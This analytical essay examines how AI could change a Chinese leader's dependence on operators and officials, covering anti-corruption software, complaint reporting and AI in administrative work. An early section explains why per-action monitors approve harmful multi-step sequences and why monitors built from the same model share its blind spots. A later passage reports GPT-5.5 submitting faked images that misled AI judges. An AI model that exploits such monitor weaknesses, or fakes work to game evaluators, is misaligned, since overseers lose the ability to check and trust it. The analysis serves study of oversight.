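
### How a leader could limit the operators' power

A leader who understood these dangers would not give one team full control of the AI. He could hire two teams and keep each ready to take over from the other, which would protect him if one refused his orders. Or he could require both to approve every important action, which would protect him if one tried to use the system for a rival. Suppose each team has a 5 percent chance of refusing his orders in a crisis and a 5 percent chance of using the system for a rival, and that the teams decide independently.

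| Arrangement | Chance that the leader's order fails | Chance that a rival can use the system |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 5% | 5% |
| Two teams, either can act alone | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two teams, both must agree | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Three teams, any two must agree | 0.7% | 0.7% |

With duplicate suppliers, the leader has little to fear from a strike, but each supplier is another group that could work for someone else. If he instead divides access so that every group is needed to run the AI, no group can use it for someone else on its own, but any of them can stop it by striking. Requiring any two of three teams to agree would protect him well against both risks, if he could find three good enough teams. Training them would also create more people able to do the job, which would reduce each one's bargaining power.

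The low figures depend on the teams being independent, which they might not be. They could use the same chips and data from the same telecom firm, and their engineers may have shared a dormitory at Tsinghua University. If there were a 2 percent chance that something swayed all the teams together, no arrangement could bring either risk below 2 percent. Sahoo and Shenk reach a similar conclusion about dividing permissions among software agents. A rule that stops an agent from relying on a condition it created raises the number of agents needed to defeat an order, but does not by itself make the system safe.

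Another answer is to have AI watch the operators. The Cybersecurity Law already encourages using AI to improve security, according to Jin Xin's report on Huanqiu, and a program could record every command an engineer types. Sahoo and Shenk identify two weaknesses. A monitor that checks one action at a time would approve every step in both of their sequences, because each step was allowed. Monitors developed from the same model as the system they watch also tend to make the same mistakes.

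Even so, this is the most convincing of the replies for the near future. The monitor does not have to catch everyone, because an engineer who thinks he has a one in five chance of being discovered and sent to prison will probably do his job. There may be only a few hundred operators in truly sensitive positions, and a state that watches more than a billion people can watch them very carefully. The monitor needs its own operators, but there could be even fewer of them, and they could work for a different ministry. This would be much like Xi's current method of having one agency investigate another, and it would leave him about as dependent on trusted people as he is now.

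Finally, AI might maintain itself. If it could find its own faults, write its own updates and direct robots to replace its chips, the leader would no longer need most of the workers in the first table. Programs are likely to take over the software work well before robots can rebuild a power supply. China would also have to make every essential part at home, since a system that repairs itself with imported chips still depends on the exporters.

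A leader whose AI ran without engineers would not have to fear them, but nobody could fix the system if it stopped obeying him. He could keep a few people able to correct it, but they could also change whom it obeyed. If he locked them out instead, he would have to trust that its makers had got its loyalty right the first time.

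## Whether AI can watch officials on the leader's behalf

Chinese investigators have used software to catch corrupt officials since at least 2012. If software let a leader see what his officials were doing, much of his principal-agent problem would disappear. He might need fewer inspectors, and he would depend less on what county and provincial officials chose to tell him.

### From separate records to an alert

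Most of this software looks for corruption, because corruption leaves records. Suppose a county transport bureau gives a road contract to a local building firm. The company register shows that a woman owns 40 percent of the firm, and police household records show that she is married to the brother of the bureau's deputy director. The property register shows that four months after the contract, the deputy director's daughter bought a flat she could not afford on her salary. No single record suggests corruption, and each is held by a different office. A human inspector would have to suspect the deputy director first and then ask three offices for his family's files. A program can match the records by identity number overnight, for every contract and official in the county.

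The program then has to pick out the suspicious matches. Investigators can write rules, such as flagging every contract whose winner has a relative in the bureau. They can also label old cases and train the program to recognize which combinations of records tended to go with bribery. Either way, the program scores each case and alerts an investigator if the score is high enough.

Even a good program produces many false alerts. Suppose a city has 10,000 officials, 500 of whom took bribes last year, and the program flags 80 percent of the guilty and 5 percent of the innocent. That makes 400 correct alerts and 475 false ones. If the city's discipline commission has the staff for 100 investigations, someone must choose 100 names out of 875. About 46 percent of the people on his list are guilty, compared with 5 percent of all the city's officials. But he could leave out all his friends, investigate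 100 of the others, and still expect to catch about 46 bribe-takers, so his superiors couldn't tell him from an honest investigator by his results.

### Zero Trust

The best-known early system was nicknamed Zero Trust. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, built it with the Party's internal control institutions, according to South China Morning Post's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (2019). It could search more than 150 protected central and local government databases, and it mapped officials' social relationships. If an official, a relative or a friend suddenly had more savings, bought a car or bid for a government contract, the program estimated the likelihood that corruption was the cause. It could also compare sources to catch invented figures, or use satellite images to check whether a village had received the road the government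 paid for.

The system needed a lot of human help. Discipline officials spent many hours labelling unusual entries by hand to train it. It was poor at explaining its conclusions, so investigators had to check them. Zhang Yi, a discipline official in Ningxiang, in Hunan province, said that his office used the results only as a reference and that people always made the final decision. After an alert, a superior could warn the official before he did anything worse, but a superior who was involved himself could use the same alert to help the official cover his tracks.

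From 2012 on, the Zero Trust system caught 8,721 government employees for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. These figures don't show that Zero Trust caught more people than ordinary investigators would have. It ran in 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country. The authorities had disciplined an estimated 1.4 million people nationwide since 2012, and 1 percent of that is 14,000. The comparison is rough, because the 30 places were poor and remote and probably had fewer officials than average.

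One researcher said the project had chosen such places to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats, especially the most powerful ones. It still met resistance, and Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua, all in Hunan, switched the system off. Zhang said his agency was one of the few still using it and was under enormous pressure. In Xiushui county, in Jiangxi, a discipline official said that nobody in government was willing to hand over data, though they usually did "with a bit of pressure". Some officials there argued that no law allowed a machine to read sensitive databases. The researchers saw little or no hope of extending the system to the whole country.

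Wang Lehang and Li Hongquan (2026), Chinese scholars of Party discipline, treat Zero Trust as a warning. They list it among failed platforms and write that it closed because it was too efficient. The original evidence doesn't go that far. A researcher on the project said only that the local governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology", and they may have disliked its legal basis or its unexplained conclusions as much as its success. Whatever their reasons, the local governments were able to turn off the system that monitored them, and a leader in Beijing gains little from a system that needs their consent.

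### The centre takes over

Local governments will find it harder to refuse now that the central authorities have taken up the idea. The discipline commission called for using big data against corruption at its plenum in January 2025. According to the communiqué in Tracking People's Daily's *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection*, it told its branches a year later to build a digital supervision system faster, and to use it strictly in accordance with rules, discipline and law. On paper, the second instruction meets the objection officials in Xiushui had raised.

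The communiqué of the January 2026 plenum gives digital supervision a single clause, and the campaign it names for the year is about making the commission's own work more standardised and lawful. *Swatting Flies & Caging Tigers* (2026), by the Indian research institute Takshashila, therefore seems to overstate the change when it describes a "Year of Digitalization" in which the commission moves from purely human investigations to algorithms that track money, shareholdings and family ties. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reports that discipline bodies are working on data centres and on platforms for supervising the use of public power, but the call for platforms that combine data on money, shareholdings and kinship across departments comes from a scholar, Liu Yi.

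The Central Committee then devoted its Fifth Plenum to Party discipline. The opening assessment in the decision it adopted on 29 October 2026 lists the rapid spread of digital and intelligent technology among several social changes that create new problems for the Party. It presents technology as one of the things making the Party harder to govern, and credits mainly Xi's leadership for cleaning the Party up.

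The most developed applications are in public tenders. In Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, the discipline commission and the provincial planning agency jointly built a system for supervising bids and, according to Wang and Li, set up a laboratory to bring AI into it. In January 2025 a Zhejiang discipline agency detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state-owned assets, after AI had flagged possible misconduct in the tenders for several public projects. Investigators found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe members of the committees that reviewed their bids. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison that November, according to a state television report relayed by Reuters. Wang Rongfei, who works for a local anti-corruption agency, said that there were too many tenders for people to look at each one, and that staff followed leads from the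 data step by step.

National guidelines followed early in 2026. The planning ministry and seven other agencies want AI to flag irregularities in tender documents, supervise review committees' decisions and look for signs of collusion among bidders. Disciplinary and law enforcement authorities would use the results as a reference, so people would still decide how to act on them.

Tenders suit this kind of program because every bid leaves a document in a standard form, and the program can compare thousands of them. Zinnbauer's *Artificial intelligence in anti-corruption* (2025) lists procurement, fraud detection and money laundering among the areas where AI has already succeeded worldwide. Welfare payments are similar. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* reports that investigators in the north-eastern city of Suihua used the language model DeepSeek in March 2025 to analyse old-age subsidies.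 They found payments to three people who had died and uncovered a wider network of fraud behind them. In another case, DeepSeek reportedly traced a bribe through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, a job that would have taken people three months.

It is harder to tell how much corruption these systems prevent. Shangyu, a district in Zhejiang, spends over 10 billion yuan a year on government construction and monitors its projects with a big-data platform. Wu Keqin (2026), writing in Zhejiang Daily, reports that the district receives fewer than ten discipline complaints a year about construction. The platform may be working, but it is also possible that people have stopped complaining or that their complaints are not counted.

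### Complaints that never went up

There is good evidence that Chinese officials deliberately withhold complaints from their superiors. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) studied emails leaked in December 2014 from the propaganda department of a prefecture in south-central China. A prefecture is the level of government between the province and the county. Part of the department's job was to read online complaints and report them to the province. Its emails contained both the reports it sent to the province and those it kept for internal use, so Pan and Chen could see what the department withheld.

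They concentrated on January to November 2014, when the department recorded 1,412 different complaints and sent 590 of them to provincial leaders. They read each complaint to see whether it accused officials of wrongdoing, and where. They also looked up where the 14 members of the prefecture's leadership had been born and had worked. In six of the twelve counties, at least two of these leaders had been born or had worked there.

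| Subject of the complaint | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture's own officials | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in counties with ties to the leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing in the other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| Everything else, such as pollution or bad schools | about 1,010 | about 430 | 43% |

The department was less than half as likely to pass on an accusation against its own bosses as one against a county where they had no ties. After Pan and Chen accounted for other differences, including how many people a problem affected, how angry the complaint was and whether the province was responsible for the matter, the prefecture was still 21 percentage points less likely to report its own wrongdoing. The gap between counties where the leaders had ties and those where they had none was 11 points and statistically much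 weaker, so there is better evidence that leaders protected themselves than that they protected their friends.

The study covers a single prefecture and one channel of communication, and nobody can prove that the emails are genuine, though their number and complexity make a forgery unlikely. But the incentives behind the behaviour are common. The prefecture's leaders, not the province, decided whether the head of the propaganda department was promoted, and Pan and Chen estimate that between 20 and 83 percent of China's prefectures had similar career incentives. The department also took little risk, because it left information out without falsifying any.

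The department had already found the complaints, so detection was not the weak point. A better AI program would have found more of them, but the same people would still have decided which to send.

AI could help by bypassing those people. Most of the complaints stayed on public websites that the prefecture had no power to censor, so anyone in Beijing could have read them. When Pan and Chen wrote, sorting through such posts took too much labour. They cite an estimate that finding the strikes mentioned in three years of posts on Weibo, a social network, would take 2,080 hours, about a year's work for one person. The central government was building its own system to monitor social media, but intended it to reach only as far down as the prefectures. Today's language models could sort such posts for every county in China with little human labour. Of the uses of AI discussed here, this would probably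 do most to reduce a leader's dependence on his officials' reports, because the information comes from people whose careers don't depend on hiding it.

Local officials would respond, perhaps by pressuring people who post complaints or by posting false complaints about their rivals. Reading the complaints also achieves nothing unless someone acts on them. By December 2016, two years after the leak, Xi's anti-corruption campaign had not touched any of the prefecture's officials, including those whom residents had publicly accused.

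### Records that offices keep to themselves

A program that searches tax and bank records can work without anyone forwarding a complaint, but only if it has the records. Wang and Li describe data scattered among personnel offices, police, market regulators, tax offices, housing departments and banks, which use different codes and formats. Some data holders don't want to share their data, or share only part of it. The discipline agencies do the same with their own tips, integrity files and case records. Because the data arrive late and incomplete, staff still do much of the collecting and analysis by hand, so the software has not yet replaced many inspectors.

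Wang Ximan and colleagues (2025) reported similar problems in the north-eastern province of Liaoning in a policy brief marked as internal material. Some local offices had been slow to put their records into electronic form. It was unclear who had authority over the data, which increased the risk of leaks. The province was also short of people who understood both investigations and data analysis. Yet Liaoning has tried to use data in its investigations. According to Wang and Li, investigators in its capital, Shenyang, opened more than 200 new cases in one year with the help of data models.

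Incomplete data is more harmful than it might seem because the gaps are unlikely to be random. If an office shares 90 percent of its records and chooses which 10 percent to withhold, the missing records may contain most of what an investigator would want. The program would then find no wrongdoing, and the leader would trust that result more than he would have trusted the office's own account.

Language models also introduce errors. Wang and Li mention models that cite the wrong law, which leads investigators to misclassify a case, and models that invent precedents. An investigator who knows the law will notice these mistakes, but the model is supposed to save time in places that have too few such investigators.

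### How officials react

Junkai Chen, of Renmin University in Beijing, ran an experiment on what happens when superiors trust a farmland monitoring system too much. Local governments must keep a minimum area under cultivation, and satellites photograph the land to check. If a field becomes impossible to farm, a sensible local official may set aside an equal area somewhere else, but the change looks like a violation on the satellite image.

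The experiment, which Chen registered as *Digital Centralization and Autocracy* (2025), involved more than 2,000 Chinese officials. Some played the higher level of government and chose how strict an order to give, with or without satellite images. Others played the lower level and learned of problems with the land that the images did not show. They could report the truth, carry out the order anyway, or deceive their superiors. When an official told the truth, the experimenters rejected the explanation and counted how many times they had to reject it before the official gave up.

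According to the registration, officials with satellite images gave stricter orders, partly because they overestimated how much they knew. Their subordinates were at first more inclined to tell the truth when they knew about the satellite, but turned increasingly to deception after finding that explanations made no difference. Ordinary citizens who played the officials' roles behaved similarly.

These results are available only as a written summary. The registration gives no effect sizes and has no paper or public data attached. It also dates from January 2025, six months after the fieldwork, so it can't show that Chen settled on the hypotheses before seeing the answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence, but its explanation of why officials lie is plausible. If that explanation is right, a leader could install a better monitor and get worse information, because his officials would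 see no point in explaining what the monitor had missed.

There is much stronger evidence for another drawback of watching officials closely. In *Frightened Mandarins*, Erik Wang (2022) compared the timing of anti-corruption inspections below the provincial level between 2012 and 2017 with 545,753 land auction records. Higher authorities decided when to inspect, for reasons that probably had little to do with local conditions, so he could compare places inspectors had reached with similar places they had not. After inspections, the officials in charge of land proposed substantially less land for auction.

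Wang tested whether the missing auctions were the corrupt ones, using data on arrests and two measures, based on land prices, of how much room for corruption each place offered. He concluded that a fall in corruption was unlikely to explain the result. Officials with heavy workloads get things done by skipping slow or unrealistic procedures. Inspectors punish them for this, so the safest response is to do less. Wang found similar effects on tax collection and environmental regulation.

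Software might do less damage than those human inspectors if it frightened only the guilty. But the present systems would have difficulty telling a useful shortcut from a corrupt one. According to Xiong's admiring essay on the Zhejiang system, *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, the system issues a warning when officials use their authority in ways that depart from established norms. The informal practices that Wang's officials relied on also depart from those norms. Software can also monitor officials continuously, whereas inspectors leave after a few weeks or months. Constant monitoring might therefore make officials more honest but less productive, and the leader would still need them to do the work.

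### Who is not on the list

Xiong also argues that China's anti-corruption AI constrains the powerful instead of controlling ordinary citizens. This is only partly true. To find a bribe paid to an official's cousin, a program has to examine the cousin too, who may be an ordinary citizen. The officials in the published cases are also not very powerful.

| Place or organisation | What the software did | Whom the investigators caught |
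|---|---|---|
| 30 counties and cities (Zero Trust) | Flagged unusual wealth and contracts | 8,721 local employees, most of whom kept their jobs |
| Suihua | Found subsidies going to dead people | People involved in a local subsidy fraud |
| Zhejiang | Flagged suspicious tenders | Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets |
| China National Offshore Oil Corporation | Helped to trace overseas business links | Li Yong, its former general manager |

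Li Yong is the only senior figure in the table. According to Yang, investigators compared decades of his work records with project documents and personal connections, and found links to partners and subordinates. Associates had hidden more than 83 percent of his illegal gains abroad. The data analysis helped build the case, but Yang does not suggest that a program identified him as a suspect.

Other Chinese descriptions have the same emphasis. In comments to CGTN (2026), the state's international broadcaster, the Beijing scholar Song Wei gave the management of village assets and the distribution of poverty relief as examples of AI in supervision. Wang and Li cite a figure that 48.3 percent of big-data supervision is devoted to poverty relief, public welfare and petty corruption among officials who deal with the public. The commission does investigate senior people, including 181 centrally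 managed officials in 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *In 2025, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection* (2026). In February 2026 it announced a case against Yi Lianhong, a former Party chief of Zhejiang. But Caixin's *Former Zhejiang Party Chief Placed Under Investigation for Corruption* (2026) quotes only the usual formula, "serious violations of discipline and law", which does not indicate how the investigators came to suspect him.

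The January 2026 communiqué calls for closer supervision of "top leaders". In Party language this means the person in charge of any organisation, from a county to a ministry, so the phrase doesn't show that software monitors the Politburo. The commission may use such tools on senior people, and would have good reason to keep that secret.

Even if it does, AI is probably least useful at that level. Human investigators can watch a few hundred people themselves. A leader most wants to know whether these people are loyal, and disloyalty leaves fewer records than bribery. Suppose two out of 200 senior figures are plotting against him, and a program is as accurate about plots as the one in the earlier example was about bribes. It would flag about 12 people, only one or two of them plotters. Its real accuracy would almost certainly be worse, since there are very few past plots for it to learn from.

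A search for corruption among the same 200 people would turn up more, and could give the leader a pretext for removing those he distrusted. He would still need another way to decide whom to distrust.

### Who reads the alerts

In the published cases, discipline officials are usually the first to read an alert. Under the Party constitution, a local discipline commission answers both to the local Party committee and to the discipline commission above it. An investigator who receives an alert about a friend of the city's Party secretary therefore works partly for that secretary. The investigator's position resembles that of the propaganda department in J. Prefecture.

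A shared platform could change this. Wang and Li expect such platforms to pass information between levels of the discipline system immediately and with less distortion. If the province saw every alert at the same time as the city, the city could no longer hide one by leaving it out of a report. This would help the centre, and the RSIS article also includes a forecast that AI will centralise power. However, the information would go to the discipline commission in Beijing, and Xi would receive what the commission passed on.

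For now the commission seems firmly under Xi's control. Its first task for 2026 is to enforce political discipline, which includes removing "two-faced people" and protecting the authority of the leadership with Xi at its core. According to Xinhua, Xi proposed the theme of the Fifth Plenum and headed the group that drafted its decision. He has used the commission against hundreds of senior officials, and there is no sign that it refused.

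But the same work has made the commission more powerful. *China's Anti-Corruption Work Is Set to Get Even More Intense* (2026), by the Indian research group ORCA, treats Zhang Shengmin's rise to vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission as a sign of the importance of the anti-corruption commission, where he is deputy secretary. Staff who can look into every senior official's money, property and relatives know things that those officials would badly want to keep secret, and could protect some of them in return for favours.

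The officials who manage the data can also be tempted by corruption. In February 2025 investigators in Guizhou, a province that has promoted itself as a centre for big data, opened a case against Jing Yaping, who had run its big-data agency. She was the second head of the agency to be investigated in less than seven months, according to Caixin's *Former Provincial Big Data Official Investigated for Corruption* (2025). The report doesn't connect the charges with misuse of data, but such officials help decide who can search the data.

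Xi could protect himself by having his own staff check how the commission handled a sample of its alerts. If the commission had improperly buried 5 percent of the alerts on which it took no action, a random sample of 60 no-action alerts would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one buried case. A small office with good language models could examine 60 files in a few days. The check would be reliable only if the office drew the sample from a complete log that the commission could not edit, and if its staff could recognise a case that deserved an investigation. Outsiders don't know whether Xi has such a check. Without one, the commission learns more about the other leaders from each database it adds, while Xi learns only what it chooses to tell him.

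## Whether AI can do the administrative work of officials

A leader who catches a dishonest county official still needs someone to do that official's job. Much of it is paperwork, which AI does well. The rest includes settling disputes and taking the blame when something goes wrong.

Suppose a county has 20 million yuan to help small factories install fire-safety equipment. An official writes the notice announcing the scheme. Her office checks 600 applications, and she decides how much each factory gets. The owner of the largest factory threatens to move to the next county unless he gets twice the usual grant, so she has to find out whether he means it. People living beside another factory want it shut. She signs the decisions, and if a factory she approved burns down, investigators will question her.

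| Part of the job | What AI does, or may do under the rules | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Write notices and reports, correct their format | Check the facts |
| Processing applications | Read the documents, suggest an answer | Approve or refuse |
| Allocating money | Match firms with subsidies, review proposals | Set the budget and the criteria |
| Bargaining with firms and residents | Answer common questions, sort complaints | Visit, persuade, make promises |
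| Taking responsibility | Nothing | Sign, explain, accept punishment |

### What the government allows

The main rules are in the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with the planning ministry in October 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation. The guidelines offer departments a "basic reference" and have no penalties of their own.

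They list 13 uses. In public services, AI may answer questions, help with applications, and find the people or firms that qualify for a policy. It may inspect roads and pipes through cameras and drones, help law enforcement officers with their cases, and predict market risks. Inside the office, it may help draft documents, search for information and assign tasks. To support decisions, it may warn of disasters, simulate emergency plans, assess policies and review projects. Its role should be "supportive" in all of these uses, so an official could use it to rank the 600 factories but should make the decision herself.

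Departments that use AI to serve the public must have a system for reviewing its output, but the review doesn't have to be manual. They can instead filter the output automatically or have several models check one another. A county could therefore answer thousands of questions a day without anyone reading the answers.

The guidelines also limit how offices adopt AI. For common tasks such as drafting, offices should use only models already on the market and registered with the regulator. They must keep secrets out of unclassified systems, label what AI has written, and warn users that it makes mistakes. They are also supposed to avoid "digital formalism", which includes buying technology for show and forcing staff to use it. Companies may build and run the systems and charge by use, so some of the operators a leader has to worry about would be private contractors.

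Lower levels of government should mostly use their superiors' systems. Provinces may run computers and AI models centrally and offer them to the cities and counties below. Cities must follow their province's requirements. Counties and townships should, "in principle", use a higher level's models instead of building their own.

### Futian's digital employees

Offices in Shenzhen, a rich southern city, had started using AI well before these rules existed. In early February 2025, Longgang district connected the language model DeepSeek-R1 to its systems to support over 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Later that month, the city launched a DeepSeek service for all its agencies, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025). Futian district attracted more attention when it introduced 70 "AI public servants" and local rules for them,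 according to Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (2025).

Most of the evidence on what these systems achieve comes from the people who run or sell them.

| Task | Announced result |
|---|---|
| Correcting document formats, Futian | Over 95% accurate |
| Auditing documents, Futian | 90% less time, under 5% errors |
| Assigning work across departments, Futian | 80% more efficient, 25% more finished on time |
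| Checking health permit changes, Futian | Minutes instead of up to a working day |
| Choosing which department handles a complaint, Liaoning | Accuracy up from 85% to over 95% |

The auditing figures come from a Futian spokeswoman quoted by China Daily, and the figures for assigning work come from Pandaily's *Chinese City Shenzhen Introduced “AI Civil Servants”*. Both outlets also reported that Futian had cut a task from five days to minutes, but China Daily said the task was producing a government circular, while Pandaily described it as "personalized customization".

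The Liaoning figure is the most informative because it compares error rates before and after the hotline adopted DeepSeek. The head of the telephone hotline's technical department told China Daily (2025) that staff used to identify the right department about 85 percent of the time. If DeepSeek now does so 95 percent of the time, the share of complaints that are misdirected has fallen by two-thirds, though he did not explain how the hotline measured this. Futian's error rate of under 5 percent is harder to interpret without knowing the staff's earlier error rate.

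The time AI saves the public can also differ from the time it saves the office. In *AI assists smart governance in Futian*, Chen Hong (2026) described an upgraded system built on the open-source agent OpenClaw. When someone applies to change a health permit, the system downloads seven types of documents, reviews them and gives staff an opinion within minutes. The old check could take a full working day. If a clerk spent only 20 minutes of that day on the file, the office saves at most 20 minutes, even though the applicant waits about a day less.

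None of these accounts mentions any posts being cut. A Futian data official told Chen Hong that the aim was to free front-line staff from long, tedious tasks so that they could provide better service. Each of the original 70 digital employees has a "human guardian" who is responsible for it because, another Futian official told China Daily, AI cannot make independent decisions.

By a rough calculation, an office might eventually cut about a third of its posts. Suppose 24 of its 40 staff draft documents and process applications, and AI does 90 percent of that work. If checking the results takes a third as long as the work used to take, the office still needs about ten of the 24, plus the other 16 staff, so it could cut 14 posts. If nobody checked, it could cut 22, but with an error rate of 5 percent, 30 of the 600 factories would get a wrong decision.

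For now, outsiders can measure how much officials use AI better than how much work it saves them. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on about 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese sources. The detector flagged almost nothing in documents from 2021. In documents from the first months of 2026, it flagged about 7 percent of the text in the Chinese sources, 5 percent in the American ones, and 13 percent at the Chinese internet regulator. Detectors can miss reworded text, and this one has had little independent testing in Chinese. The Chinese documents also came from central bodies, which may use AI differently from county offices.

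### How much more AI could do

AI's general ability has improved much faster than these deployments suggest. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, and measured how often a client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported further improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

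The projects include design, video and data analysis, and half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. They are a better test of whether AI can finish a long job alone than of whether it can run a county. By mid-2026 the agents also had better supporting software, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work, so better models account for only part of the improvement.

The same project casts doubt on letting models check one another. Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI, the AI judges overestimated the score of one model, GPT-5.5, almost threefold. GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of one three-dimensional design, and a judge could discover this only by opening the design itself. Similarly, a county official may not be able to detect false claims in a factory's application without visiting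 the factory.

China is only slightly behind in the models its offices could use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) examines models that anyone can download, which a government could run on its own computers. The best of these on 3 December was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier on an index of general ability, so it was about three months behind the best public models. That is a short delay for a bureaucracy that may take years to change its procedures.

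Models do less well in tests on ordinary office work. Epoch AI, an American research institute, tried to automate tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on average. Hong (2026) wrote in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the stronger models that followed still fell short of what Epoch expects from an employee. If Raschka's index is a fair guide to office work, a Chinese county could already use a model that would do about two-thirds of such a job properly. But someone capable of doing the whole job would have to find and finish the other third.

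Bargaining is harder to automate, perhaps less because AI lacks the ability than because bargains depend on credible promises. AI could read the factory owner's accounts, estimate what moving would cost him and advise the official to refuse. But suppose he would stay if the county promised him a new road next year. The promise has to come from someone with the power to keep it, and he has to believe that person will still have that power next year. The county could let software make such promises, but it would then have to keep even the bad ones.

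Responsibility stays with people for a similar reason. In May 2025 a village official in Hunan used AI to write a notice about online discussion of an algal bloom and posted it in the villagers' chat group. The notice threatened to trace comments and detain serious offenders, which had no basis in law. The township's discipline commission opened a case against the official, according to Huashang Bao's *想用AI省事，结果差点翻车* (2026), a newspaper's reprint of reports on AI in local government. An executive at a company that makes such software told the reporters that punishing an AI is useless. Punishing local officials does help a leader, because the public can blame them for what went wrong. If one system made the decisions in every county, people would have more reason to blame Beijing.

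### Reports nobody researched

Drafting is the part of the job that AI does best, but its drafts can leave a leader worse informed. Huashang Bao describes an official, whom it calls Song Ping, whose superior wanted a report on problems in a local industry before drawing up new rules for it. Song asked an AI tool for four local cases, and it supplied them with names, places and figures. Song checked the cases before submitting the report and found that two were old stories from a neighbouring county that the tool had attached to local firms. The other two involved companies that did not exist. Song spent the whole evening rewriting the report.

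Other officials do not check what AI writes. Some local offices used AI to invent the number of public service projects they had completed, and their superiors ordered them to correct the reports. In another place, AI wrote several thousand words on the findings of a field trip before the trip began. Song, who has worked both in a township and on secondment to a provincial department, thought provinces and cities were more careful because inspectors concentrate on them and treat invented data as fraud. If so, false information is most likely to come from the lowest levels of government, where a leader has the fewest other sources.

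Officials invented figures long before they had AI, and *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) reported new cases in June. But making up a detailed report used to take some work, and now it takes a sentence or two of instructions. *不能依靠AI当“笔杆子”* (Xie Lin, 2026), a commentary in Sichuan Daily, recommends asking officials for less paperwork and judging them less by it. Some places have instead made the rate of AI use an appraisal target, according to Huashang Bao, although the guidelines warn against forced use.

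A leader could also use AI to read the reports. It could compare them with the company register, which would have exposed the two firms that didn't exist. It would have had more trouble with the old stories, because the firms in those were real. If 50 counties report the same problem, that would normally be strong evidence, but if they all used the same provincial model to write their reports, the model might have put the same guess in each one.

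### What officials want from automation

Local officials buy many of these systems themselves, even though automation could reduce their power. Bu, Chen and Miao (2025), in *Digital technology, meritocracy and rent-seeking, experiment in China*, tested one explanation on 2,000 civil servants. They asked some whether their pay had recently fallen, and others how many competitors they had beaten in the civil service examination. Participants then chose between two devices for collecting fire-safety data from businesses. One automatically sent everything to higher levels of government, and the other let an official decide what to send.

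Being asked about pay made officials more likely to choose the device that left them in control, and the effect was stronger when they had also been thinking about their examination success. A corrupt official could use such a device to demand money from a factory owner for keeping a bad reading out of the system. To test whether the participants realised this, the researchers used a list experiment, which lets people agree with an embarrassing statement without revealing that they did. Participants report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Some people's lists include the embarrassing statement, and the difference between the groups' averages shows how common that view is. The results suggested that officials did realise the device could be used this way.

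The researchers say they ruled out other motives, including distrust of technology and a desire for power. But their public record of the experiment gives no effect sizes, and they registered the experiment about a year after it ended. It also shows what officials choose after a reminder about their pay, while real counties may buy systems for other reasons. Still, the experiment suggests that when local officials support a digital project, it is useful to ask whether they can stop the data before it reaches their superiors.

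### Whether the provinces lose control

The guidelines would take some of that choice away from counties. In the fire-safety scheme, a program might score each factory from 0 to 10 on danger and on the jobs it provides.

| Factory | Danger | Jobs | Score if danger counts for 70% | Score if danger counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

Whoever sets how much danger counts toward the score decides which factory gets the money. Factory A ranks first if danger counts for 70 percent, and factory B if it counts for 40 percent. A county can set that percentage when it runs its own program, but on a shared platform the province can set it and can see when a county departs from the result.

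Beijing gains much less from this arrangement. The guidelines call for each province to set up a single platform for its government's models, computing power and data, and to keep one record of them all. They do not require particular models, so provinces can choose their own suppliers. A province also has money to spend on the platform and can decide which cities get help first. Cowhig points out, in introducing a Chinese article on AI and corruption, that whether automated auditing favours the centre depends on who controls the data and who defines abnormal behaviour. Under the guidelines, the province would often do both.

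Local knowledge also gives the lower levels some protection. In one case that Huashang Bao describes, officials used AI to plan rural development without surveying the land. They had to start again because the irrigation system did not suit the ground, which someone who knew the area could have told them. Cheap AI can also help people with local knowledge act on it. *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that a local official in Beijing's Miyun district used AI to write a flood-control program in about a month for just over 20 yuan. The program tracks rainfall, places at risk of landslides and similar disasters, and the relocation of residents. The rule against counties building their own large models does not prevent them from writing small programs like this one.

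Shared systems are therefore likely to move power from counties and cities to provinces. This could be worse for the leader, because a county secretary has almost no say in who leads China, while a provincial secretary may sit on the Central Committee or even the Politburo. A provincial secretary whose staff run the software in every county of the province would also be harder to replace at short notice and would know more than Beijing about what happens in those counties.

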